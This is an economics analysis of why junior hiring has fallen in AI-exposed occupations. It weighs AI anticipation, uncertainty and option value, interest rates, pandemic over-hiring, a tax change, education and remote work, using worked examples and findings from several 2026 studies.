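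Beginners usually pay off later than the example assumes. Suppose the yield starts at 5 and rises to 15, 20, 30 and 30, for the same total of 100. If AI arrives after year one, the firm now loses 35 instead of 20, and hiring stops being profitable at *p* = 0.67 instead of 0.78. The firm starts to wait at *p* = 0.46 instead of 0.5, a much smaller change, because a firm that starts training a year late also misses the trainee's last and most productive year. Late payoffs make firms more cautious about juniors, but in this example they do so mainly by making the hire less profitable rather than by making waiting more useful.

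### Expecting AI and being unsure about it

When *p* is above 0.78, the firm holds back in anticipation, because it expects AI to make the hire unprofitable. When *p* is between 0.5 and 0.78, it holds back because it doesn't know whether AI will do so and would rather find out first. In both cases, the firm leaves the vacancy open this year and fills it next year if AI has not arrived, so its payroll records would be identical.

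Better information would affect the two differently. The firm at *p* = 0.6 hired as soon as it knew its average payoff for certain, but a firm at *p* = 0.9 would not. Its employee would bring in an average of −1 after year one, so the hire would lose 11 with or without the uncertainty. If uncertainty about AI's capabilities is holding firms back, reliable forecasts of those capabilities could restore some hiring even if they were no more reassuring than what managers already believe. If the cause is anticipation, only more reassuring forecasts would help.

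The difference also affects how long firms can go on waiting, because waiting helps only if the firm learns something in the meantime. In the example, the firm learns everything it needs to know within a year. If AI were instead equally likely to take over the job in any given year, a firm that waited a year would face the same decision again, having lost a year of work. It should either hire now or not hire at all.

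According to ADP's figures, by July 2026 young people's employment in highly exposed jobs had been falling year over year for 34 months, much longer than the pause in Bloom's simulation. Defenders of the option-value account can reasonably reply that each new generation of AI models settles some questions and opens others, so firms remain uncertain. But that reply makes the theory harder to refute, and a pause of nearly three years looks more like anticipation than waiting for uncertainty to resolve.

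### How costly is it to let a beginner go?

American employers can dismiss most workers at will, and the law generally doesn't require them to pay severance. Without the 10 in severance, the firm in the example waits only when *p* is above 0.67. If recruiting and training also cost 15 instead of 30, the firm never waits, because the first year's yield of 20 would more than cover the cost of the hire even if AI were certain to arrive after a year.

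Being able to wait matters to a firm only when hiring and training a beginner involves costs it can't recover that are larger than what the beginner yields in the first year. This is plausible for a trainee accountant who needs a year or more of close supervision. It is much less plausible for a customer service representative who answers calls alone after a few weeks, yet hiring has weakened in customer service too. If waiting were the main cause, hiring should have fallen most in jobs with long and expensive training, but the examples economists usually give don't fit that pattern.

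Employers have reasons besides severance to avoid layoffs. Layoffs can raise their unemployment insurance taxes. They also damage morale among the remaining staff, and a firm that dismisses its graduate recruits after a year will find it harder to recruit the next class. Managers may also dislike laying people off. These drawbacks are hard to quantify, but a manager can avoid a layoff in 2028 by not hiring in 2026.

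### Hiring before the gains arrive

Marc Sumerlin, an economist who worked in George W. Bush's White House, has warned on ABC News (Australia) that firms will stop hiring before AI brings benefits. That order makes sense because the value of a new employee depends on the next several years. A manager deciding whether to hire has to consider what AI will do in 2028, while one deciding whether AI can take over a report this afternoon only needs to know what it can do now. Expectations about AI should therefore affect hiring before they affect output.

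*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that 31.3% of the firms it surveyed expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, while 5.5% expected AI to increase it. Firms can also overestimate how soon AI will reduce their need for workers. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, report that about a year ago, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months, but only 14% said in this year's survey that it had. If firms based their hiring on the earlier expectations, some of them turned away people they later needed.

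The most developed version of the argument concerns Britain. McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive* reports that between the three months to May 2022 and the three months to May 2025, online job advertisements fell by 38% in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21% in those with low exposure. Yet while nearly 80% of the world's largest companies were using AI somewhere in the business, only around 20% reported a tangible effect on earnings, and 90% of the projects meant to automate a whole business process were still pilots.

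McKinsey argues that firms paused some recruitment because AI was already saving time on individual tasks and might bring large gains later. It rules out large gains in output as the cause, because they had not yet appeared.

The absence of company-wide gains is good evidence against wholesale replacement of staff, but poor evidence that AI was doing no work that a beginner would have done. AI can replace a hire without first raising a company's earnings. If five analysts each save an hour and a half a day on drafting, their department may manage without a sixth, and nobody would notice the difference in the accounts of a company with 30,000 employees. That is automation by any reasonable definition, and the time savings in McKinsey's own explanation are of this kind.

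The size of the effect is also uncertain. Advertisements in low-exposure occupations fell by 21%, and a similar fall unrelated to AI could account for more than half of the decline in highly exposed occupations. McKinsey lists other causes of the general slowdown, including higher interest rates, geopolitical uncertainty, cautious households and rising employment costs. The comparison also starts six months before ChatGPT's release, when Britain had about 1.3 million vacancies. Three years later it had 0.7 million. Any occupation that had boomed unusually in early 2022 would show an unusually large fall, whatever its exposure to AI.

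The decline also does not look concentrated in junior jobs. Advertisements fell by 33% both in the occupations that young graduates typically enter and in those typical of older graduates. This compares occupations rather than entry-level and senior posts within them, so it could miss employers becoming choosier about experience.

### Changing what employers believe

Researchers can change what managers expect, rather than infer it, and see whether they hire differently. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, did this with German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They emailed everyone on the profession's official register, using more than 80,000 addresses, and asked respondents what percentage of the core work in four occupations could be automated as of 2024.

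The survey then randomly assigned respondents to four groups. Those in the control group saw only their own answers, while those in the other three also saw estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute calculates the share of an occupation's core tasks that a computer could perform with current technology. Its figures were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors, well above what most respondents had guessed.

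Those who saw the figures revised their beliefs upward, especially about clerks and assistants. They also expected higher revenue and profits, and were more likely to plan staff training, but they did not change their plans for hiring or dismissals. Brüll and colleagues linked the responses to Germany's largest collection of online vacancies and found no change in the jobs these firms advertised.

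This result counts against the anticipation account, since employers who had just learned that machines could do far more of a junior's job than they had thought kept recruiting as before. But it may not generalize. German tax practices have struggled for years to find enough clerks. They also charge according to a national fee schedule, so they profit from faster clerks by taking on more clients, which gives them a reason to keep hiring. And a tax adviser who reads that a computer could do 100% of a clerk's core tasks, but still employs several clerks, may reasonably conclude that the figure is not a forecast about their jobs.

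One group, firms that already used AI regularly, did respond by planning both less hiring and fewer dismissals. That looks like a small version of the low-hire, low-fire market, and it suggests that forecasts matter more to managers who have seen what the technology can do.

The experiment does not test the option value of waiting. It raised employers' estimates of how much work machines could do but was not designed to change how sure they were of those estimates. An official figure may well have both raised the estimates and made employers surer of them, in which case the two changes would have pushed hiring in opposite directions.

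### Firms can also wait to buy AI

Uncertainty about AI gives firms a reason to delay all kinds of commitments, including to AI itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI across the business now, run a pilot, or wait. Full deployment has a large sunk cost, because the firm has to move its data, redesign its procedures and retrain people around a system that may soon be out of date. The numbers in the model are illustrations rather than estimates. Tewari works at a venture capital firm that invests in AI and business software.

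In each of two periods, AI that is fully in use earns the firm an amount proportional to *k* × *m*, where *k* is the firm's skill at using AI and *m* is how capable the AI is. A firm that waits sees the next period's AI before deciding, and deploys it only if the earnings would exceed the cost. If the firm's skill is 0.8 and the cost is 2, *m* must be above 2.5.

If the firm knows that *m* will be 1.8, it will never deploy, so waiting is worth nothing. If *m* is equally likely to be 1 or 2.6, the average is still 1.8, but waiting is worth something because the firm can deploy in the good case and decline in the bad one. Deploying today is worth the same either way, because a firm that has already paid can't avoid the bad case, so only the average matters. More uncertainty therefore makes waiting more attractive compared with immediate deployment. It also makes pilots more attractive, since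 they cost little and teach the firm how to use AI.

The best choice also depends on how much of AI's later improvement an installed system can absorb without a costly rebuild. In one of Tewari's examples, with AI's expected future capability at 1.8 times its present level, the three choices are worth:

| Share of later improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
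| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

A firm should pilot a rigid system but deploy a flexible one. Faster expected progress can even delay the deployment of rigid systems, because it adds more to the value of next year's AI than to the value of a system installed today. McKinsey found that most ambitious automation projects were still pilots, as one would expect if many firms reasoned this way.

Tewari doesn't model jobs, but an insurer that puts off buying claims software still has claims to settle, so it needs analysts for longer. Uncertainty about what AI will be able to do therefore discourages hiring, because a trainee might become redundant, but also encourages it, because the AI that would replace the trainee is not yet worth buying. The outcome depends on which commitment is harder to reverse. A firm that can cancel an AI subscription at a month's notice but has to train its staff for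 a year will tend to hold back on hiring, while one that would have to rebuild its central systems to use AI may hire.

A firm that holds back on both has to get the work done another way, such as through overtime or temporary staff, or turn away business. Temporary contracts and internships let it do so without a long commitment. If uncertainty were the main reason for weak junior hiring, firms would probably be using more temporary workers and interns in exposed occupations, even as permanent hiring fell.

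There is some evidence that firms have delayed commitments because of AI. Tewari cites a 2026 working paper by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms with more AI-exposed workforces reduced their investment after ChatGPT's release. They attribute this to uncertainty and the option to wait. However, this finding is about investment, not hiring, and these firms may have been cutting investment in 2023 because of higher interest rates.

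### A hiring freeze without any uncertainty

Junior hiring can also stop and later recover at a firm that knows exactly what AI can do. In *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) model firms that have a fixed amount of work and employ juniors and more productive seniors. In each period, some juniors learn enough to become seniors, and some people at both levels leave. They assume that hiring and dismissing people is free.

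In the long run, the ratio of juniors to seniors depends only on these movements:

juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave / (share of juniors who learn enough × share of juniors who stay)

The formula does not include productivity, so if AI makes everyone more productive, the firm shrinks but keeps the same ratio of trainees to seniors. It still needs the same number of trainees to replace each senior who leaves.

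The transition can be difficult. The table shows how many juniors a firm with 100 tasks employs, calculated from the model's equations using values from two of Friebel and colleagues' simulations. Before AI, a senior completes 1.4 tasks and a junior completes one. In the first simulation, AI raises these figures to 2.42 and 1.02, so nearly all the gain goes to seniors. In the second, it raises them to 1.45 and 1.35, so juniors gain most.

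| Juniors employed | Before AI | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors gain most | 43 | 1 | 40 | 26 | 31 | 30 |
| Juniors gain most | 43 | 30 | 35 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

In the first case, the firm already has 41 seniors when AI arrives. They can now complete 99 of the 100 tasks by themselves, so the firm needs only one junior. But 41% of the seniors leave each period, and with hardly any juniors to promote, the firm has only 24 seniors in period 2 and needs 40 juniors. This hiring overshoots, and junior employment swings up and down before it settles. In the second case, junior employment falls less at first and recovers steadily.

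In the model, junior hiring stops because AI is already doing more work, and it recovers once enough seniors have left. An economist who saw only the stop and the recovery might conclude that firms had been waiting for uncertainty to clear, but no firm in the model is waiting. The model therefore supports automation as a cause more than it supports deferral. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reports that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, cut entry-level hiring in coding roles rather than dismissing staff, which resembles the start of the freeze in the model.

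### Uncertainty about other things

In the worked example, *p* was the chance that AI would take over the job, but the calculation would be the same if it were the chance that a tariff, a recession or the loss of a large client would end the job. In *Measuring the Effects of Firm Uncertainty on Economic Activity*, Handley and Li (2020) measured American firms' uncertainty from the language of the reports they must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They found that uncertainty had large effects on investment, even after controlling for a firm's industry and for shocks that changed over time. The study predates ChatGPT, so firms can clearly become cautious for reasons other than AI.

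General uncertainty could also reduce hiring more in exposed occupations than in others. Many exposed jobs are professional ones with long training, so a firm worried about overall demand would save more by postponing those hires than by postponing warehouse hires. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people delegate tasks to AI, and it is less clear why worry about tariffs or demand would cause that.

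No study described here measures capability uncertainty directly and relates it to hiring. Handley and Li measured uncertainty of every kind together, Gandhi and colleagues inferred it from how exposed a firm's workforce was, and Brüll and colleagues changed the level of employers' beliefs. Researchers could easily measure it directly by asking managers for low, middle and high estimates of the share of a junior's work that AI will be able to do in two years, and then following their hiring. Two firms might both give a middle estimate of 50%, but one with a range of 45% to 55% and the other with a range of 10% to 90%. If firms are waiting because they don't know what AI will do, the second should hire fewer beginners than the first. If they are acting on what they expect, the width of the range should make little difference.

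## The case for interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

Firms may also have stopped hiring beginners for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates to bring down inflation. By the summer of 2023 it had raised them by more than 5 percentage points, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that these increases are the most plausible cause of the fall in young people's employment that the Stanford economists found in the ADP payroll records. They were responding to the first version of the Stanford study, and both work at Google, which has an obvious interest in AI not being blamed.

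### Too early for AI

They first argue that firms had little time to replace young workers with AI. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused it, firms across the country would have had about six months to decide that AI could replace beginners, build it into their systems, secure their data and reorganize the work. OpenAI released ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with data protections for companies, only at the end of August 2023. In the last quarter of that year, fewer than 6% of businesses with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services.

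That survey question probably missed some uses of AI, such as an accounts department drafting letters with it. Since November 2025, the bureau has asked about all uses of AI, as SIEPR notes. Still, the timing is a problem for the view that AI was already doing beginners' work in early 2023. It is less of a problem for the deferral explanation, because a manager can leave a vacancy unfilled before the firm uses any AI.

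Iscenko and Curto Millet then looked for an earlier cause in 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, which the data company Lightcast had collected online. They divided 767 occupations into quintiles by AI exposure, using the same scores as the Stanford study. Advertisements for the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began to raise rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. On this account, the hiring slowdown that began that spring led to the fall in employment after November 2022, as people left and firms did not replace them.

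Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that exposed occupations suffered most because of the sectors their workers are in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. They describe these sectors as the most sensitive to the cost of capital and to economic uncertainty. This is suggestive, but about 62% of the most exposed workers are in other sectors.

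They also note that advertisements for exposed occupations fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. But the Fed was cutting rates at the time, so the episode can at most show that exposed occupations are sensitive to bad economic news in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found in payroll records that hiring during the pandemic fell less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, so actual hires do not seem to have followed the same pattern as advertisements.

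A general slowdown in hiring could still look like a problem specific to beginners, because the youngest age group depends most on new hires. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while every other age group stays the same size. This explains the difference between young and old workers, but not the difference between exposed and other occupations, which requires hiring to have fallen further in the exposed ones.

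In the most exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior posts have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and junior advertisements leveled off sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect junior advertisements to have fallen more. This supports the interest-rate account, but only weakly, because Lightcast infers seniority from job titles and descriptions, and an employer can leave an advertisement unchanged while picking a more experienced applicant.

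### How higher rates reach a junior vacancy

Higher interest rates reduce the present value of a firm's future earnings. At 2% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth $82 now, but at 6% it is worth only $56. The present value of $100 due next year falls only from $98 to $94. A software company whose investors expect most of its profits in the 2030s therefore loses much more of its value than a supermarket chain with steady profits, and finds it harder to raise money for new staff.

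The same arithmetic applies to a trainee, but the effect is smaller. The trainee in the earlier hiring example costs $30,000 up front and brings in $100,000 over five years, most of it in the last three. If the firm discounts future income at 5% a year, the hire is worth about $54,000 after the upfront cost. At 10%, it is worth about $41,000, which is still a good reason to hire. An increase of five points would stop only those hires that were barely worth making.

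Higher interest rates probably reduce hiring mainly by reducing the amount of work available and the money to pay for it. When mortgages become expensive, banks have fewer applications to process. Startups that depend on investors' money have to make it last longer, so they spend less on other companies' software. Firms in this position stop recruiting because they have less to do, and they may not calculate the lifetime return on a trainee.

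Beginners also depend on other people changing jobs. When a senior analyst leaves for a better post, the firm may promote someone to fill the gap and hire a graduate for the junior job. In a slowdown fewer people risk quitting, so fewer of these openings appear. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite research by John Haltiwanger, Henry Hyatt and Erika McEntarfer (2018), who found that movement up this job ladder rises and falls with the economy, especially for younger workers. They also cite LinkedIn figures from July 2025, when entry-level hiring was 23% below its pre-pandemic level and overall hiring was 18% below. The figures suggest that the slowdown hit almost everyone, and beginners somewhat more, but they do not separate exposed occupations from the rest.

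### Are exposed occupations sensitive to interest rates?

The interest-rate account works only if exposed occupations react more strongly to rates than others do. In *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market*, Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020) measured how unemployment in 32 groups of occupations responded to interest rates between 1978 and 2019. The Fed usually raises rates when the economy is strong, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the increase with the effect of the strong economy. They therefore used a statistical model with 146 economic indicators to isolate rate changes that the Fed's usual responses do not explain, then traced unemployment in each group for six years after such a change. Unemployment rose most among transport workers, including truck drivers and freight movers, and hardly at all in medical occupations.

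Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, compared these estimates with AI exposure scores and found that occupations more exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. They also split occupations at the median for interest-rate exposure. In both halves, young people's employment fell more in the most AI-exposed occupations than in the average one.

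In the August 2026 version of their main study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for interest-rate exposure to compare occupations with similar sensitivity to rates. This barely changed the estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 in the quintile most exposed to AI, which was −0.178 with the control and −0.179 (the gap of 17.9 percentage points) without it.

This result is not decisive, because the estimate would also have stayed the same if the measure failed to identify the occupations that the 2022 increases hit. There are several reasons to suspect that it does. Zens and colleagues estimated the measure from changes in rates before 2020, and it mostly reflects effects on industries that produce goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The measure is also coarse. It treats all administrative support workers as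 one of its 32 groups, for example, and does not vary by age, although young workers may well be more sensitive to rates than older ones.

The measure also tracks unemployment rather than hiring. It comes from the household survey, which does not link people to an occupation that never hired them, so it is least informative about the people in dispute. If a bank canceled its graduate program because of higher rates, for example, banking would still look insensitive to rates.

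The regression results also give some reason to suspect that the measure misses something. The occupations it classifies as sensitive to interest rates tend to have low AI exposure. If higher rates reduced young people's employment in those occupations, the losses would have hidden part of the AI gap, and controlling for interest rates should have widened it. The gap did widen among workers aged 26 to 30, from 4.8 to 6.2 points, but it did not change among the youngest workers. Either interest rates had little effect on the youngest workers, or the measure captures little of how rates affected them.

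*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) also concludes that the Stanford economists' note on interest rates does not rule out an effect of monetary policy.

Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Zens and colleagues to support the interest-rate explanation, because that study found that rate increases hurt people whose tasks are easy to automate. But those tasks were routine, such as repetitive factory or clerical work, and computers and robots could do them before generative AI. Zens and colleagues found no significant relation for abstract tasks, which make up much of the work in AI-exposed professions. The interest-rate explanation gets more support from their finding that unemployment rose further in occupations that firms could move abroad because the work requires neither face-to-face contact nor presence on site. That description fits a lot of AI-exposed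 office work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also object that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked in 2023. The objection is fair, but Zens and colleagues found that differences between occupations were largest one to two years after a rate increase, and that unemployment took three years or more to settle. If rates were the main cause, the gap should still have been growing in 2025, but more and more slowly. Instead, the shortfall among young workers grew by four points in the eleven months to June 2026.

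### Tests on hiring, and a comparison with Sweden

In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) tested the interest-rate account with data on hiring itself, from administrative records that link employers to their employees. Tucker estimated that employment, hiring and separations in industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. The combined effects of these changes through 2023 could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment of 22-to-24-year-olds by mid-2025, or about 3 points of a 12% decline. Tucker found no evidence that these effects could explain the rapid drop in hires.

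This is better evidence than the Stanford control because it measures hiring directly, but it counts only surprise changes in interest rates. Much of what the Fed did in 2022 and 2023 was a predictable response to high inflation. If the predictable increases also reduced young people's employment, the share due to interest rates would be larger than a quarter.

Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) used that gap to see which event the fall in hiring followed. It compared the most AI-exposed quarter of occupations with the rest, using 4.6 million advertisements from the country's largest recruitment site, and estimated a separate change after each event. Relative to the other occupations, advertisements in the exposed ones fell by about 12% after April 2022.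 The further fall after ChatGPT's release was about 6% and not statistically significant.

Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that the fall in advertisements fits higher interest rates better than AI. Yet they found almost no correlation (0.04) between an occupation's AI exposure and its sensitivity to monetary policy. Higher rates should therefore have affected exposed and other occupations about equally, which doesn't explain why advertisements fell 12% further in the exposed ones. The pandemic hiring boom ended at about the same time and could explain the difference. The timing of the fall also depends on how one measures exposure. With the American scores from Eloundou and colleagues, more of the fall comes after ChatGPT's release.

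Lodefalk and colleagues found a different pattern in employment than in job advertisements. They used monthly records for all Swedish employees to compare more and less exposed staff at the same employer. By early 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3%. An employer's borrowing costs cannot explain this if they affect all its staff equally.

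Using the same method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the American decline became significant only in 2024. They accept that the earlier falls were "at least partly" due to other factors. So higher rates and the end of the boom may explain much of what happened in 2022 and 2023, and something else may explain the later decline. But comparing jobs within the same employer doesn't fully rule out the effect of interest rates. If a bank responded to expensive credit by hiring fewer analysts but as many security guards as before, a gap would appear between its exposed and less exposed staff even if it used no AI.

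### Over-hiring and a change in tax law

Technology companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were low and people spent much more time online. Many then found they had too many staff. Suppose a company has 130 developers, needs 110, and loses 10% of them each year. If it hires nobody, it has 117 after one year and 105 after two. It therefore stops recruiting for well over a year, without dismissing anyone or using AI, and then has to start again. Over-hiring can explain a deep fall in recruitment, but it does not easily explain one that continues four years later.

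The fall also extended beyond technology. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the gap in young people's employment growth, and leaving out technology firms, the companies most often accused of over-hiring, narrows the 19-point gap by less than 3 points. Other industries may still have over-hired, since banks and consulting firms also expanded. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that exposed occupations as a whole had already lost their pandemic gains by November 2022.

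SIEPR reports that online job postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than postings for other occupations. This sign of recovery fits a correction after a boom better than it fits automation, because programming is among the things AI does best. However, it is weak evidence of a recovery for beginners if the new postings ask for several years of experience.

A change in tax law may have made the correction worse. Before 2022, American companies could deduct research spending, including software development, from their taxable income in the year they spent it. From 2022, a 2017 amendment to Section 174 of the tax code required them to spread the deduction for work done in the United States over five years. The first year counted as half a year, so they could deduct only 10% of the cost in that year.

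Under the old rule, a startup that took in $1 million and paid its developers $1 million had no profit and owed no federal income tax. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 of that pay, so it had a taxable profit of $900,000 and owed $189,000 at the 21% corporate rate, with no money left to pay it.

The tax change could plausibly explain weak hiring of developers in 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't explain the wider pattern well. It applied to experienced developers as well as beginners, and it gave firms no reason to hire fewer receptionists or customer service representatives. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their results still hold when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, which is also evidence against the tax explanation. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, and the gap has continued to grow.

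### Why education matters most

The pandemic also disrupted the schooling of people now looking for their first jobs. Someone who turned 22 in 2024 was 18 when universities closed their classrooms. If these graduates learned less, employers might prefer older applicants regardless of what AI can do. Since AI-exposed jobs often require a degree, the drop in hiring them would appear mainly in those occupations.

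Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for this and other shocks to graduates by controlling for each occupation's college share, the proportion of its workers with a degree in 2017. This control changes their estimate more than any other. The table shows how many percentage points lower young people's employment growth was in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one, with standard errors in brackets.

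| Control | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 (3.6) | 19.3 (3.3) |
| Interest-rate exposure | 17.8 (4.1) | 17.4 (3.8) |
| College share | 9.1 (5.3) | 5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, college share and remote work | 8.0 (5.7) | 5.1 (7.5) |

In the economists' preferred sample, controlling for college education halves the estimate, from −0.18 to −0.09, and makes it much less precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about 19 points to a gap of 1 point in the other direction, so the data are consistent with education explaining almost all of the gap or none of it.

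The imprecision arises because education and AI exposure are closely correlated. No more than 35% of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed occupations, so the regression has few occupations with which to separate the two. The following invented example shows what the control does, using percentage changes in young people's employment.

| | Less exposed to AI | More exposed to AI | Gap |
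|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations with few graduates | +10 | +1 | −9 |
| Occupations with many graduates | +1 | −8 | −9 |

Suppose nearly all workers in less exposed occupations are in the top row and nearly all workers in more exposed occupations are in the bottom row. A simple comparison of the two groups then gives a gap of about 18 points, from +10 to −8. Controlling for education means comparing occupations within the same row, where the gap is 9 points. The other 9 points are the difference between occupations with few graduates and those with many, and the disagreement is about what caused that difference.

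If occupations with many graduates did worse because of disrupted schooling, or because higher interest rates hit graduate employers hardest, then education is a confounder and 9 points is the better estimate of AI's effect. But universities mostly teach codified knowledge, which language models are good at applying. A high college share may therefore indicate that AI can do much of an occupation's work, which the exposure scores only partly capture. In that case, controlling for education removes some of AI's effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accordingly describe education as a possible channel for AI and treat the two figures as a range. "Channel" is slightly misleading, since AI cannot have changed how many workers had degrees in 2017. The college share would be more like a second, cruder measure of exposure.

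The evidence is mixed when occupations are separated by the share of workers with degrees. Where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed occupations. That looks like a shock to graduate jobs generally, but hardly any of these occupations have low exposure, so one would expect small differences anyway. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment has grown in the least exposed occupations and fallen in the most exposed, and this split extends to workers up to age 30. A weak job market for graduates cannot easily explain that pattern.

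Employment fell most where people delegate tasks to AI, but the main regression behind this finding includes only the three measures of AI use and doesn't control for education. If people delegate more in occupations with many graduates, part of the result could also reflect other things that have happened to graduates' jobs. Adding the share of college graduates in each occupation to the regression would be a simple way to test this.

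## The case for remote work

People can do many graduate jobs from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work predicts the shift away from hiring beginners better than AI does. Remote work spread suddenly in 2020 and much of it stayed, mostly in the office occupations that also score highest on AI exposure. An economist who looks only at AI exposure could therefore mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

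### What a remote beginner costs

A new analyst who gets stuck while working from home has to send a message and wait, rather than ask the person at the next desk, and a manager has fewer chances to notice a mistake. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, who found that software engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they worked near their colleagues. The gains were largest for younger engineers and recent recruits. The same economists estimated that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since 2019.

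Lambert and Schindler built these costs into a model of what a firm gains from each person it employs. The value of a senior worker is

Vₛ = (Fₛ − wₛ) / (r + δₛ)

Each year the senior adds Fₛ to the firm's output and costs wₛ in pay. Dividing by the discount rate, r, plus the rate at which seniors leave, δₛ, turns this yearly gain into a total value. The value of a junior is

Vⱼ = (ηFⱼ − φFₛ − wⱼ + λVₛ) / (r + λ + δⱼ)

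Here ηFⱼ is the value of the junior's own work, and wⱼ is the junior's pay. Supervising the junior takes a share φ of a senior's time, so the firm loses φFₛ of senior output. Juniors learn enough to become seniors at the rate λ, and λVₛ is the value of that prospect to the firm each year. The rate λ also appears in the denominator because promotion ends the worker's time as a junior.

Remote work makes supervision take longer, which raises φ, and slows juniors' learning, which lowers λ. Suppose a senior produces $120,000 a year and earns $90,000, while a junior produces $84,000 and earns $44,000. The discount rate is 5%, and each year 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave. A senior is then worth $200,000 to the firm. If recruiting costs are the same for both, the junior share of hires is Vⱼ / (Vⱼ + Vₛ), where Vⱼ and Vₛ are the values of a junior and a senior to the firm.

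| | Share of a senior's time | Average years to promotion | Value of a junior | Junior share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the office | 20% | 4 | $132,000 | 40% |
| More supervision | 25% | 4 | $120,000 | 38% |
| Slower learning | 20% | 5 | $124,000 | 38% |
| Both | 25% | 5 | $111,000 | 36% |

The example holds the value of senior workers' time fixed. In the full model, heavier supervision also makes their time scarcer and more valuable, which shifts hiring further toward senior workers.

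Slower learning reduces the junior share only if a senior is worth more to the firm than a junior. This may not be true at a call center that promotes few of its agents, in which case only the cost of supervision would matter. The remote-work explanation is therefore strongest for jobs in which firms train people for more senior roles.

The model shows that remote work could reduce junior hiring, but not that it did. If AI made the junior's work worth $6,000 less a year, the junior's value would fall to $120,000, as it does with the extra supervision.

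### Separate and joint estimates

To compare the two explanations, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The hiring records come from the data company Revelio Labs, which compiles them from résumés, mostly on LinkedIn. Revelio sorts jobs into seven levels of seniority by title and work history, and the economists counted the bottom two as junior. The advertisements come from Lightcast, and those requiring three years of experience or less counted as junior. Many advertisements state no experience requirement (about 55% in the United States and 80% in Australia), so the economists gave more weight to those that stated one but otherwise resembled those that didn't.

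In all four countries, the junior share of hires has fallen to between 8 and 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

They took AI exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and measured remote-work exposure as the share of an occupation's job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered one or more days of remote work. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

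The economists then estimated how much more the junior share fell between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025 in occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher. They did this for each exposure separately and then for both in one regression. They first compared occupations within states or regions, then groups of occupations within firms.

| Change in junior share, in points | AI alone | AI, with remote work included | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included |
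|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires, by state and occupation | −1.34* | −0.41 | −1.69* | −1.42* |
| Hires, by firm and occupation | −1.59* | −0.45 | −1.88* | −1.57* |
| Advertisements, by state and occupation | −0.63* | +0.11 | −1.04* | −1.12* |
| Advertisements, by firm and occupation | −1.03* | −0.15 | −1.29* | −1.17* |

*Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.*

AI exposure and remote-work exposure each look like a good explanation for the fall in hiring when considered alone. When the regressions include both, the remote-work estimates barely change, but the AI estimates shrink until they are no longer distinguishable from zero.

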